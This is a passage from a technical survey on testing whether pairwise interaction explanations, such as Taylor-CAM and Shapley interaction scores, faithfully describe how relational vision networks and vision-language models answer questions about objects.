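Statisticians disagree about how safe the assumption is. *A Note on High Dimensional Linear Regression with Interactions* (2014) defends it by arguing that an interacting variable's own effect is almost never exactly zero. But a nonzero effect can still be too small to rank in the top 10%. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) cites evidence from industrial experiments that strong heredity may fail in practice. In simulations in *Strong Sure Screening of Ultra-high Dimensional Data with Interaction Effects* (2018), a search method based on heredity found meaningful interactions only when individual effects were present.

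The 2014 note also points out that heredity can depend on how we centre the variables. For images, it likewise depends on the baseline, because the sign has an effect of its own only if the baseline already contains the car.

### What to report beside the list

The top four scores are hard to interpret without the rest of the table. Suppose they are 10, 9, 8 and 7. If the other 296 pairs average 0.01, the top four make up 92% of the total, but if the others average 1, they make up only 10%. This share should be computed from absolute values, so that positive and negative scores don't cancel, and not from squares, which exaggerate the share of the largest scores.

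A list with a high share may still explain little if most of the output comes from single objects or larger groups. *shapiq* (2024) measures how much of the variation in a model's outputs on masked inputs the scores reproduce. In its examples, adding pair scores to single-input scores improved the fit a lot, but pairs were not enough when larger groups dominated. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues needed about 200 terms, including single inputs and larger groups, to describe their models' outputs well, so four pairs could cover only a small part of that.

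The order of the pairs may also be unreliable. When scores are estimated from random samples, two pairs with nearly equal scores at the cutoff can switch places between runs. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) found that scores with a low average error can still produce different rankings, and measured how much the top five and top ten words overlapped between runs. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) offers tests that confirm a top-k ranking at a chosen error level by drawing extra samples for near-ties. Both papers deal with single inputs, but the same checks would work for pairs.

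Small changes to the image are another source of instability. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) added noise to inputs and found that interactions among few variables were more stable than those among many. This supports using pairs rather than larger groups, but it doesn't show how often the top four pairs would change.

Retraining the network can also change the list. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which compared 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds, the order of importance of two features was unstable for 23% of all comparisons. On French car insurance data, Gao and Sun found that a second model reproduced 78% of the pattern of the strongest pair, vehicle age and brand, but only 3% of the pattern of the fifth, vehicle age and region. The first model may still rely on its fifth pair, so that pair may correctly explain the first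 model, but it doesn't show what such models generally learn.

For the closest-object question with six objects, a more informative list could look like the table below. The numbers are invented, and the last column shows how many times each pair ranked in the top four across 20 repeats with slight noise in the image.

| Pair | Score for "circle" | Share of total | In the top four |
|---|---|---|---|
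| Green square, orange circle | +3.0 | 43% | 20 |
| Green square, blue square | −1.1 | 16% | 19 |
| Orange circle, blue square | +0.9 | 13% | 17 |
| Green square, yellow circle | +0.5 | 7% | 11 |
| Green square, red circle (fifth) | +0.4 | 6% | 9 |
| The other ten pairs together | | 16% | 4 |

A plain list of four would include the yellow circle and leave out the red one, although the two are almost tied. It would also give the first and fourth pairs the same kind of boxes, although the first pair's score is six times the fourth's.

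## Tests in which the right pair is known

Checking a list of top pairs is easier when we already know which pairs belong on it. We can see which inputs interact in a formula by reading it. In a synthetic scene, the question determines which objects a correct solution has to relate, although a network may reach the answer in another way. Lerman and colleagues tested their methods on both, and CLEVR-XAI uses synthetic scenes to test heatmaps on a much larger scale.

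### Formulas with known interactions

Lerman and colleagues tested T-NID on ten functions, each with ten inputs and therefore 45 pairs. If a function contains a term such as x₈·x₉·x₁₀, all three pairs in that term count as interacting. They trained a small network on each function, ranked the pairs and computed the AUC, the probability that a random interacting pair ranks above a random non-interacting one. They repeated this ten times.

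| Function | T-NID | NID | GLIDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| F₂ | 0.885 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| F₄ | 0.998 | 0.85 | 0.951 |
| F₇ | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.751 |
| F₉ | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.754 |
| Average of the other six | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.938 |
| Average of all ten | 0.975 | 0.92 | 0.892 |

T-NID's lead over NID comes entirely from four functions. On the other six, NID is slightly ahead.

An AUC this high doesn't guarantee that the top pair is right. Suppose 8 of the 45 pairs interact, and the ranking is perfect except that one non-interacting pair comes first. The AUC is then 1 − 1/37 = 0.973, almost exactly T-NID's average, but someone who sees only the first pair gets a wrong answer.

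The test also doesn't show whether an error comes from the explanation method or from the network. A network can learn an interaction that the formula doesn't contain, and a method that reports this interaction loses points even though it describes the network correctly. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) separates the two sources of error by running every synthetic experiment twice. The first run uses the true function as the model, so any error belongs to the explanation method. The second run uses models fitted to noisy data.

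Some of its functions also have a known interaction at each single input, of the form c(xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ), where μᵢ and μⱼ are the inputs' averages. When c is positive, the interaction is positive if both inputs are above average and negative if only one is. These known values can therefore be used to check the sign and size of each individual explanation. T-NID's benchmark checks only a ranking for the function as a whole, whereas an explanation of an image concerns one input.

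For groups of three or more inputs, Lerman and colleagues' comparison covered only the groups that T-NID or NID had found.

| Group size | T-NID | NID |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

NID scores 0.08, far below the 0.5 expected from a random order, and the pool of groups may explain much of the gap. Suppose the pool contains two true groups that only T-NID found and one false group that only NID found. If groups that a method didn't find go to the bottom of its ranking, NID ranks the false group above both true ones and scores 0.

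T-NID's advantage for larger groups also depends on the network. When Lerman and colleagues added a separate part for the effects of single inputs, T-NID scored 0.713 on groups of four, against 0.723 for NID. With this modified network, the scores for groups of five came from only two of the ten functions. Finding the right pairs evidently doesn't ensure finding the right triples. On F₆, T-NID's AUC for pairs was 0.954 with the standard network, but its score for groups of three was 0.103 with the modified one.

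### Taylor-CAM's top pair

For images, Lerman and colleagues trained a Relation Network on Sort-of-CLEVR. For each of three questions, they randomly chose 20 images on which the network answered correctly, and marked the reference object and the objects relevant to the answer. Taylor-CAM and GLIDER each scored a hit if the boxes of their top pair overlapped the marked pair. Grad-CAM scored a hit if its two hottest regions included the marked pair.

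The paper gives only percentages. The brackets below contain 95% intervals computed from them with Wilson's formula, which suits small samples.

| Question | Taylor-CAM | Grad-CAM | GLIDER | Random pair of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 90% (70–97) | 35% (18–57) | 60% (39–78) | 7% |
| Furthest | 55% (34–74) | 50% (30–70) | 35% (18–57) | 7% |
| Same shape | 60% (39–78) | 40% (22–61) | 45% (26–66) | about 17% |

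Taylor-CAM is clearly better than Grad-CAM on closest-object questions. Its lead over GLIDER, 18 hits to 12, is less certain, since two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about 6% of the time. On furthest-object questions, Taylor-CAM has 11 hits and Grad-CAM has 10, which is no evidence that either is better. On the last two questions together, Taylor-CAM has 23 hits out of 40, Grad-CAM 18 and GLIDER 16, and chance could easily produce these gaps. If all three methods were tested on the same images, comparing them image by image would be more precise, but the paper reports only the totals.

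All three methods beat a random choice among the 15 pairs of objects. A random choice is right more often on the counting question because several pairs may be correct. On average, 2.5 of the other five objects share the reference object's shape, so 2.5 of the 15 pairs are correct if the reference object paired with any matching object is accepted.

A random pair is a weak baseline, though, because the question names the reference object's colour. A method that found only that object and picked the other at random would be right 20% of the time on the first two questions and 50% on the third. Taylor-CAM's 60% on counting questions is therefore compatible with finding only the reference object.

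Counting any overlap as a hit probably favours Taylor-CAM most on closest-object questions. For example, the centres of the green square and the orange circle are 13 pixels apart. If both are 10 pixels wide and lie in the same row, the square could cover pixels 7 to 17 and the circle 20 to 30. The grid's first cell, from 0 to 15, would then contain most of the square, and the second, from 15 to 30, would contain the rest of it and the whole circle. Neighbouring regions that share one object often rank high. This pair would link the square with itself but still count as a hit, because its boxes touch both marked objects. This can't happen when the two objects are at opposite ends of the image, so it may account for part of the gap between 90% and 55%.

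The comparison with Grad-CAM has the opposite bias. Grad-CAM's two highest-scoring regions may cover the same object, and it then misses the right pair even if its second-highest-scoring object is correct. Using its two highest-scoring objects would be fairer. It would also be more informative, because Taylor-CAM's pair scores can reduce to products of single-region scores when all the curvature comes from the softmax. If those two objects were the right pair as often as Taylor-CAM's top pair, the test would give no reason to prefer pair scores.

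### Guessing the question from the picture

Lerman and colleagues also showed ten people the top four results for 15 images, without the questions. Each person guessed which of six objects the question was about and which of the three questions had been asked. For objects, the table averages the published scores over the colours.

| Correct guesses | Taylor-CAM | GLIDER | Grad-CAM | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
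| Question: closest | 76% | 39% | 44% | 33% |
| Question: furthest | 55% | 39% | 14% | 33% |
| Question: same shape | 48% | 24% | 30% | 33% |
| Average of the three | 60% | 34% | 29% | 33% |
| Object | 31% | 18% | 16% | 17% |

The average over the three questions is the most useful figure because always guessing the same answer can't inflate it. Someone who always guessed "closest" would get 100%, 0% and 0%, or 33% on average. By this measure, only Taylor-CAM's pictures helped. Grad-CAM's 14% on furthest-object questions is well below chance, probably because its heatmaps can make these questions look like closest-object questions.

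Ten people and 15 images give 150 guesses, but those guesses are not independent. If everyone guessed for every image, Taylor-CAM's percentages are only possible with five closest, four furthest and six same-shape images. In that case, the 55% comes from four images, and one unusually clear image could change it a lot. The methods also seem to have been tested on different images, since none of Grad-CAM's 15 had a purple reference object while the other two methods' samples did.

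People identified the question much more often than the object. With Taylor-CAM, they guessed the object correctly from 10% of the time for purple to 47% for pink. A viewer who doesn't know the object can still notice that the boxes in each pair are close together and guess "closest". The study therefore mainly measures whether the pattern of pairs differs between questions.

Such a difference is informative, but it doesn't show how the network found the answer. The network receives the question as an input, so the question can affect the scores even if the network never makes the comparison. A program that ignored the network and drew boxes around the nearest objects for "closest" and the most distant ones for "furthest" would probably do very well in this study. A more direct test would be to have people predict how the answer changes when one object moves, or pick out a network that compares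 the wrong objects.

### CLEVR-XAI

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) avoided the problem of small samples by generating the correct answers automatically. Their benchmark has 10,000 CLEVR-style images. To get an exact mask for each object, they rendered every scene a second time with the lights off and each object in its own colour.

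Each of the 39,761 simple questions is about an attribute of one object. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the correct mask covers the sphere. The 100,000 complex questions include spatial relations, comparisons and counting, and the choice of mask for them is less obvious.

CLEVR generates each question from a small program, in which every step passes its result to the next. In one example, the program selects the shiny objects, narrows these down to a small brown sphere, and then finds the other objects of the same size. Arras and colleagues define three masks from these steps:

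- Unique contains every object that the program singles out, here only the brown sphere.
- Unique First-non-empty adds the last set of objects that the program finds, here the three other small objects.
- Union contains the objects from every step except the initial list of the whole scene. Here this adds a large shiny cylinder.

None of these masks is correct for every network. For "How many objects are left of the grey cube?", the Unique mask contains the cube but not the objects to be counted. The Union mask includes objects that a program considers at intermediate steps, but a network might never process them separately.

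Two metrics compare a heatmap with a mask. Mass accuracy is the share of the total heat that lies inside the mask. If the mask has K pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the K hottest pixels that lie inside it. A uniform heatmap's mass accuracy equals the share of the image that the mask covers, so the chance level is much lower for one small object than for several large ones.

The network was a Relation Network with 93.3% accuracy on CLEVR. The table gives average scores for correctly answered questions. The complex questions exclude counting questions, on which the network made more mistakes, and questions about whether an object exists when the answer is "no". Arras and colleagues compared ten methods, but the table has eleven rows because Excitation Backprop is a setting of LRP.

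| Method | Simple, mass | Simple, rank | Complex, Unique, mass | Complex, Unique, rank | Complex, Union, mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
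| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Guided Backprop and Deconvnet change how derivatives pass back through the ReLUs, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Guided Backprop's scores by Grad-CAM's heatmap. SmoothGrad averages the derivatives over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad computes their variance over the same copies.

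The ranking hardly changes between simple and complex questions, and LRP does best throughout. Grad-CAM's poor result also matters for pairs, since it was the main method Taylor-CAM was compared with. Grad-CAM's scores come from a coarse grid, so its heatmap spreads beyond small objects. Its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 on objects of more than 1,000 pixels.

Arras and colleagues got these scores by trying many settings for each method and keeping the one that scored best on the simple questions. Integrated Gradients reached 0.71 with a baseline image in the dataset's average colour, but only 0.27 with a black image, the original choice of baseline. Someone explaining a network could not choose settings this way without already knowing the correct explanation.

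They also checked the assumption that the heat should lie on the object in question. Information about colour can only come from the object itself, and restricting the test to colour questions raised the top three methods' best scores by at most 0.02. This supports the masks for simple questions but doesn't settle which mask is right for a comparison.

### What a pair version would need

A heatmap can get a perfect mass accuracy on a complex question without highlighting both objects. For "Is the cube the same size as the sphere?", the Unique mask contains the cube and the sphere, but a heatmap with all its heat on the cube still has a mass accuracy of 1. Its rank accuracy would be about 0.5 if the two objects were equally large, so rank accuracy does penalize the missing sphere. Neither metric measures whether the network compared the two objects.

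A version for pairs could use the same programs and object masks but list the correct pairs of objects. The question about the cube and the sphere has one obvious pair. For "What color is the thing right of the red sphere?", the narrow set contains only the sphere paired with the object to its right. The wide set pairs the sphere with every other object, because a network may have to check all their positions to find the one on the right. As with the masks, a benchmark should report both.

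The scores for pairs of regions would then have to be converted into scores for pairs of objects, but the metrics could stay the same. Mass accuracy would be the share of the absolute pair scores that belongs to the right pairs. A scene with three objects has three pairs and a scene with ten has 45, so with one right pair, the chance level falls from 33% to about 2%. Results should therefore be broken down by the number of objects.

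The most important addition would be questions for which multiplying two heatmaps can't identify the right pairs. One question could relate A to B and C to D, while another relates A to D and C to B. The same four objects matter in both, so only a method that links them correctly would pass both. Standard complex questions often have just one reference object, so highlighting the right two objects is enough to pass.

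### Newer benchmarks for pairs

No published benchmark seems to specify the right pair of objects within a single image, but several from 2025 and 2026 come close. *XAI-Units* (2025) includes a model in which a binary variable switches the weight of another variable. The two interact by design, but the expected explanation has one score per variable, so a method can pass without identifying the pair.

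The four-photograph test scores pairs of a word and an image patch. Baniecki and colleagues introduced it with FIxLIP and call its answers "pseudo ground-truth" because they assume that the model matches each word to the right photograph. The score therefore depends on the model as well as the method. With four objects, FIxLIP scored 0.85 on CLIP and 0.89 on SigLIP-2, another encoder of the same size. In the later experiments by Baniecki and colleagues, meta-attributions from attention no longer led exCLIP on the larger MetaCLIP-2, where both scored 0.86.

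Under the original definition, the chance level also depends on the signs of the scores, so it isn't always the stated 0.25. A positive score counts as correct if the word and the patch belong together, and a negative score counts as correct if they don't. Three quarters of the word-patch pairs don't belong together, so an explanation that gives every pair the same positive score gets 0.25, one that gives every pair the same negative score gets 0.75, and random signs give 0.5 on average. FIxLIP and exCLIP both produce negative scores, so 0.5 is a better baseline for them. Their results are still well above 0.5, but by a smaller margin than over the published baseline.

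### Randomisation checks

A method might find the right objects without depending on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test for this for single-input heatmaps. The test replaces the trained weights with random ones, all at once, layer by layer from the output down, or in only one layer at a time, and compares the new heatmap with the original. If the heatmap barely changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a second test, which retrains the network on shuffled labels.

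Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed the randomisation tests. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed them but did much better than the other two on CLEVR-XAI. Arras and colleagues suspect that changing the weights makes the test too far removed from the prediction that the method should explain.

Their objection has some support. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights, and that in earlier work the results varied with the task and the model. But a high score on CLEVR-XAI can't replace the randomization check. A program that located the object named in a simple question would score perfectly without using the network. LRP's best setting relied on essentially the same z⁺ rule that gave Sixt and Landgraf similar heatmaps for right and wrong answers. A good explanation method should do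 well on both tests, because they measure different things.

No randomisation check of a method that scores pairs seems to have been published. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) found that removal-based scores for single inputs reliably pass this check, on networks ranging from a small one for wine data to ResNet-50. Scores that combine several removals would probably pass too, since they use only the network's outputs. The study also computed each explanation twice with the original weights, to see how much random sampling alone changes it. Pair scores estimated by sampling would need the same control.

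For Taylor-CAM, a network with random weights would also measure chance better. It would show how often the top pair touches the marked objects merely because neighbouring regions tend to score high and any overlap counts. If this happened in half of the closest-object images, the 90% would be much less impressive.

Passing the check would not show that the scores measure interactions. If Taylor-CAM's pair scores are just products of single-region scores, randomizing the network's weights will change them too, even though such products don't measure any interaction between the regions.

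Detecting this requires a case in which no pair interacts. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) includes such cases in a benchmark for auditing whether personal attributes affect a language model's answers jointly or only separately. It starts from real answers, generates data with separate effects but no interactions, and then shifts the answers for a few chosen combinations of attributes by a known amount. The benchmark can therefore measure both recall, the share of planted interactions that a method finds, and precision, the share of its findings that are real.

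An equivalent for images would be a Relation Network that processes every pair of regions but only adds up scores of single regions. Any strong interaction a method reported for its logits would be a false alarm. Adding a product term for one chosen pair of objects to the pair function g would then create a single interaction of known size.

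## What a top-ranked pair does and does not say about the reasoning

Suppose the green square and the orange circle rank first for the question "What shape is the object closest to the green one?" It is tempting to conclude that the network answered by relating these two objects. That conclusion needs four premises:

- The two objects interact.
- The answer depended on this pair more than on any other.
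- The network compared the property in the question, which here is distance.
- No other object affected the comparison.

Agreement with an annotated pair doesn't establish any of these, because a network can reach the right answer in another way.

Whether two objects interact can depend on the scale of the output. Suppose a "stop" score is 1 for an empty road, 2 with a sign, 3 with a car and 6 with both. The interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. But the sign doubles the score with or without a car, so the interaction is 0 if we use the logarithms of the scores. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) warns that skewed or bounded outputs can produce spurious interactions of this kind, which disappear after a suitable transformation. Computing the interaction scores from both the logits and the probabilities would show which pairs' ranks depend on the scale.

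### An unexpected pair that may reveal a shortcut

Yield-or-Go, a toy driving task designed by Lerman and colleagues, shows how useful an unexpected pair can be. Its cars (rectangles) and signs (triangles) all have different colours, and the red triangle is the yield sign. The right answer is "stop" if the image contains both a yield sign and a car, and "go" otherwise.

In some images, Taylor-CAM linked the yield sign to a car, as expected. In others, it linked one car to all the other cars. Lerman and colleagues concluded that the network had learned the shortcut of checking that there is a car and that no car is red. If every image contains exactly one red object and that object isn't a car, it must be the yield sign. Arras and colleagues call networks that rely on such cues Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

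A test that accepts only the sign and a car as correct would count these explanations as errors, although they may be the most useful in the experiment. However, the pairs of cars are weaker evidence of a shortcut than they seem. Suppose an image contains the yield sign, a blue car and a green car. The table shows the interactions under the correct rule and under the shortcut, with an output of 1 for "stop" and 0 for "go".

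| Pair | Third object | Correct rule | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and blue car | Green car absent | 1 | 0 |
| Sign and blue car | Green car present | 0 | 0 |
| Blue car and green car | Sign absent | 0 | −1 |
| Blue car and green car | Sign present | −1 | −1 |

With all three objects in the image, the two rules give identical scores, and the two cars are the only interacting pair among those shown. They interact under the correct rule because either car is enough for "stop" when the sign is present. A network that uses the sign correctly could therefore also have the two cars as its top pair. Taylor-CAM's derivatives measure the effect of small changes rather than removals, but they also describe the network only near the full image.

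The shortcut is a good hypothesis that still needs a test. One test is to recolour the red triangle in a colour that no other object has, because the correct answer then becomes "go" while the shortcut still gives "stop". Swapping the colours of the triangle and a car would not help, since both rules then give "go". Arras and colleagues caution that networks can behave unreliably on altered images unlike those in training, and an image with no red object is one of these. But the two rules agree on every image with exactly one red object, so the test requires an unusual image.

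Some "go" answers also depend on a missing object, which no pair can include. If there is a car but no yield sign, the answer is "go" because the sign is missing. Adding a yield sign and checking whether the answer changes to "stop" would test this.

### Ties

Taylor-CAM can miss the right pair when two objects lead to the same answer. Lerman and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of the circle furthest from a pink square, where the two furthest circles are both blue. Sort-of-CLEVR questions about shape have the same problem. In the scene with the green square, the other objects, from nearest to furthest from it, are the orange circle, the blue square, the yellow circle, the red circle and the grey square. Suppose a network correctly outputs 1 if the closest object present is a circle, −1 if it is a square, and 0 if the green square or all the others are missing. The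 Shapley interaction index of the green square and the orange circle is 1.3, the highest of all 15 pairs.

If the blue square is changed to a circle, the orange circle is still the closest object, and the network still finds it in the same way. But the pair's score falls to 0.3, and the green square gets the same score with each of the other three circles. The four circles tie because exchanging one for another never changes the output, whichever other objects are present. *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains that symmetry is one of the axioms that define the Shapley interaction index, so the index must treat such inputs alike. In Sort-of-CLEVR, the two objects closest to the reference object have the same shape in half of all images, so these ties are common.

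The network would have answered "circle" without the orange circle, so the scores correctly describe the output, which didn't depend on that object being there. But a low score can't show that the network ignored a pair.

Changing an object's shape instead of removing it resolves the tie. If the orange circle becomes a square, a correct network changes its answer to "square", but changing the yellow circle to a square does not affect the answer. For Lerman and colleagues' question about colour, the equivalent test is to recolour the furthest circle.

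### Redundant objects

Two redundant objects have a negative interaction. For example, if the output is 1 when either or both are present and 0 when neither is, their interaction is −1. Such a pair can rank first even if the network never compared the two objects.

Suppose a scene has two circles to the left of a green square, and the question is "Is there a circle to the left of the green square?" With the green square present, the interaction between the two circles is −1. With both circles present, the interaction between each circle and the green square is 0, because the other circle already makes the answer "yes". Ranking pairs by absolute interaction in the full image therefore puts the two circles first, although the network only has to compare each circle with the green square.

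A negative interaction score can mean that the two circles are redundant, but it can also mean that one object cancels the other's effect. Moving the circles distinguishes these cases. If they are redundant, the answer stays "yes" when either circle alone moves to the right of the green square and becomes "no" when both do. If the answer also stays the same whenever the circles swap places on the left, there is no reason to think that the network compares them.

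*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) points out that scores for single objects can't reveal redundancy. If the green square were always present, each circle would get a Shapley value of 0.5, the same as in a network that adds 0.5 for each circle.

A network may also use only one of two redundant inputs. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* found that models trained on data with two nearly identical variables relied mainly on one, so the explanation labelled the other inactive instead of redundant. This label was correct for the models, even though either variable could have been used alone. If a network uses only the first of the two circles, their interaction is 0, and moving that circle to the right changes the answer to "no" even though the other is still on the left.

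### Which relation the network used

A pair score is a single number, so it doesn't show whether the network compared distances, shapes, colours or something else. In a Relation Network, g receives the features and positions of two regions and could compute many different relations from them. Taylor-CAM sums the cross derivatives over all the features, so its score doesn't show which features interacted. It takes these derivatives with respect to 24 features per region, which don't include the position tags that a network may need to compare distances.

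Several relations can lead to the same answer and plausibly the same top pair. Suppose the orange circle and the blue square are to the right of the green square, and all the other objects are to its left. One network finds the object nearest to the green square, and another finds the nearest object to the right of it. A third answers "circle" if the green and orange objects have different shapes and "square" if they have the same shape. The table shows what each network answers after one change to the scene.

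| Change | Nearest object | Nearest on the right | Compares shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Circle | Circle | Circle |
| Orange circle moves to the left, still 13 pixels away | Circle | Square | Circle |
| Orange circle moves 26 pixels away, still on the right | Square | Square | Circle |
| Green square becomes a circle | Circle | Circle | Square |

Each network has a different pattern of answers. The original image and its top pair would not be enough to tell the networks apart, and an annotation that marks the green square and the orange circle as the right pair would not help.

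If the network answers many varied questions of the same kind correctly, a viewer can reasonably assume that it used the relation in the question, because the network that compares shapes would fail on at least half the scenes in which the green object is a circle. That evidence comes from the network's accuracy, not from the pair score.

### Objects outside the pair

Moving the blue square to within 10 pixels of the green square changes the answer to "square", even though the green square and the orange circle do not move. Every other object can affect which one is closest to the green square, so a pair score has to combine the effects of many different scenes.

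With the correct network, the Shapley interaction index for the green square and the orange circle in the original scene is 1.3, an average over 16 contexts. The difference of differences is 2 in nine of them, 1 in one and 0 in six, so no single context gives 1.3.

We can also calculate how much of the variation in the output comes from pairs. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) does this for features inside a network by including each feature at random and dividing the variation in the output among single features, pairs and larger groups. If we do the same for the correct network, including each of the six objects with a probability of one half, single objects account for 40% of the variation, pairs for 42% and larger groups for the remaining 18%, which a complete table of single and pair scores would leave out. Reproducing the output exactly requires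 terms for groups of every size, but *Beyond Additivity* notes that larger groups are increasingly hard to communicate, which is a good practical reason to stop at pairs.

We can test whether a network compares the rival objects by moving two of them. Suppose one network compares all the distances to the green square, while another checks for any object within 20 pixels of it. The blue square starts 25 pixels away, and we gradually move the orange circle outward. The first network switches to "square" when the circle passes 25 pixels, because the blue square is then the closest object. The second network stops detecting the circle at 20 pixels. If we repeat the test with the blue square at 28 pixels, the first network switches at 28, but the second still stops detecting the circle at 20.

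This test measures an interaction between two movements instead of two removals, so the question remains valid throughout. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) presents a general method for explaining the change from one specified input to another, including interactions between the features that changed. The method could divide the credit for a change in the answer between the two movements, but the experimenter must choose which movements to compare.

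### Plausible, faithful and informative explanations

An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person and faithful if it matches what the network computes. The pairs of cars in Yield-or-Go look wrong at first but may be faithful. Arras and colleagues mention a similar case from earlier work, in which image classifiers labeled a lush, hilly landscape as a herd of sheep. A heatmap highlighting the hills would explain that mistake faithfully, though one highlighting a sheep-shaped rock might look more plausible.

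In Lerman and colleagues' user study, people guessed the question from the pictures but did not predict anything about the network, so the study mainly tested plausibility. The researchers also trained a network to detect whether a COCO photograph contained both a person and a car. The network overfitted the limited training data and had lower test accuracy, but the explanations still looked sensible. A method that tends to highlight the two most prominent objects could produce sensible-looking explanations whether or not the network had learned to combine those objects.

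Faithfulness is not enough either. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give the example of an explanation that merely repeats the prediction. It is perfectly faithful but useless. They therefore ask whether an explanation is informative, which they define as follows:

1. Start with all the functions that the network might compute, given what we already know about it.
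2. Keep those that give the observed output for this input.
3. Of these, keep those that would also receive the same explanation.
4. The explanation is informative if the remaining functions form a less complex set than those left after step 2. Complexity here means how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

By this definition, the derivatives at one input are not informative if the network might compute any differentiable function. The proof relies on changing a function only in a tiny area around the input, which can give it any slope there without affecting its values at other sampled inputs. Derivatives become informative if we know that the function has small slopes and little curvature, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold for nearby inputs too.

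Günther and colleagues study tabular data and explanations for single inputs, such as derivatives and Shapley values, not interactions. But their argument seems to apply to cross derivatives too, because changing a function in a tiny area can alter its curvature at a point as easily as its slope. If so, a top Taylor-CAM pair from one image reveals little about how the network treats other arrangements of the same objects. Finding the same top pair after many small movements of the objects would be better evidence, but not a guarantee.

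### Do the impossibility results apply to pairs?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, shows that attribution methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result holds for moderately rich classes of models, which include neural networks. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two functions equal the sum of its scores for each function. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value are both complete and linear. In the paper's experiments on images, such methods also performed close to chance.

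An input's score doesn't show whether a small increase in that input would raise or lower the output. For example, x and 3x − 2x² both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so any complete method that measures the change from x = 0 to x = 1 gives x a score of 1 for both functions. But at x = 1, the first function has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of −1.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend their result to groups of inputs only where the inputs' effects are additive, which excludes interactions. No published theorem seems to cover pair scores. The pair methods Integrated Hessians and Shapley-Taylor do have similar properties, since both are linear and complete. The Shapley interaction index is linear but not complete.

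The original theorem can't settle the matter for Integrated Hessians. Each input's terms add up to its Integrated Gradients score, so a full table of pair scores contains all the information the theorem covers, plus extra numbers that might help.

Still, the basic problem carries over to pairs. Multiplying both functions by a second input, y, gives x·y and (3x − 2x²)·y. With x = y = 1 and a baseline of 0, each product is 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise, so every removal-based index gives the pair a score of 1. The cross derivatives at this point are 1 and −1, so a small increase in x makes y matter more in the first function and less in the second. Integrated Hessians does give these two functions different scores, but a different curve could be chosen to make its scores match too. This example shows that completeness doesn't protect pair scores from the same kind of failure,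 but it doesn't prove that they are as bad as guessing.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that scores for groups can succeed. This supports looking beyond single objects, although a group's score can include its members' separate effects. *The Attribution Impossibility* argues that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The argument covers single inputs, but a claim that one pair ranks first deserves similar caution when several objects carry the same information.

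Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know about the model and then running it repeatedly to find out. For example, we could place the orange circle at 100 random positions and count how often the network names the shape of the object closest to the green square. The margin of error would be at most about 10 percentage points, whatever function the network computes.

Sort-of-CLEVR suits such tests because many edits produce images that could have appeared in the training data. Moving an object, changing its shape or swapping the colours of two objects still leaves six objects in six colours. If the green and grey squares swap colours, a network that uses the green object as its reference should answer about the neighbours of the square that used to be grey. In a photograph, the same edits can leave visible traces or make the scene unnatural, so the network may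 change its answer because of these flaws.

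## Checking pair explanations by intervening inside vision-language models

Editing an image shows what an answer depends on, but not where a network holds the relevant information or which of its parts use it. An interchange intervention tests this by copying an internal state from one run of a model into another and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. Researchers first applied the method mainly to language models, but four recent studies use it, or a close relative, on relations in vision-language models. Some of their results support explaining an answer in terms of two objects, while others suggest that much of the information about a relation lies outside the objects' image regions.

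### Copying a state between two runs

A typical vision-language model has two parts. A vision encoder turns the patches of the image into vectors, called image tokens, and a language model then processes these together with the words of the question. Every token has a state, a vector that each layer updates, and the model produces its answer from the state of the last token. An interchange intervention has three steps:

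1. Run the model on an original input and on a counterfactual input, which differs from it in a known way, and save the states from the counterfactual run.
2. Run the original input again, but at one layer replace the states of some tokens with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the answer is now the one that the copied information implies.

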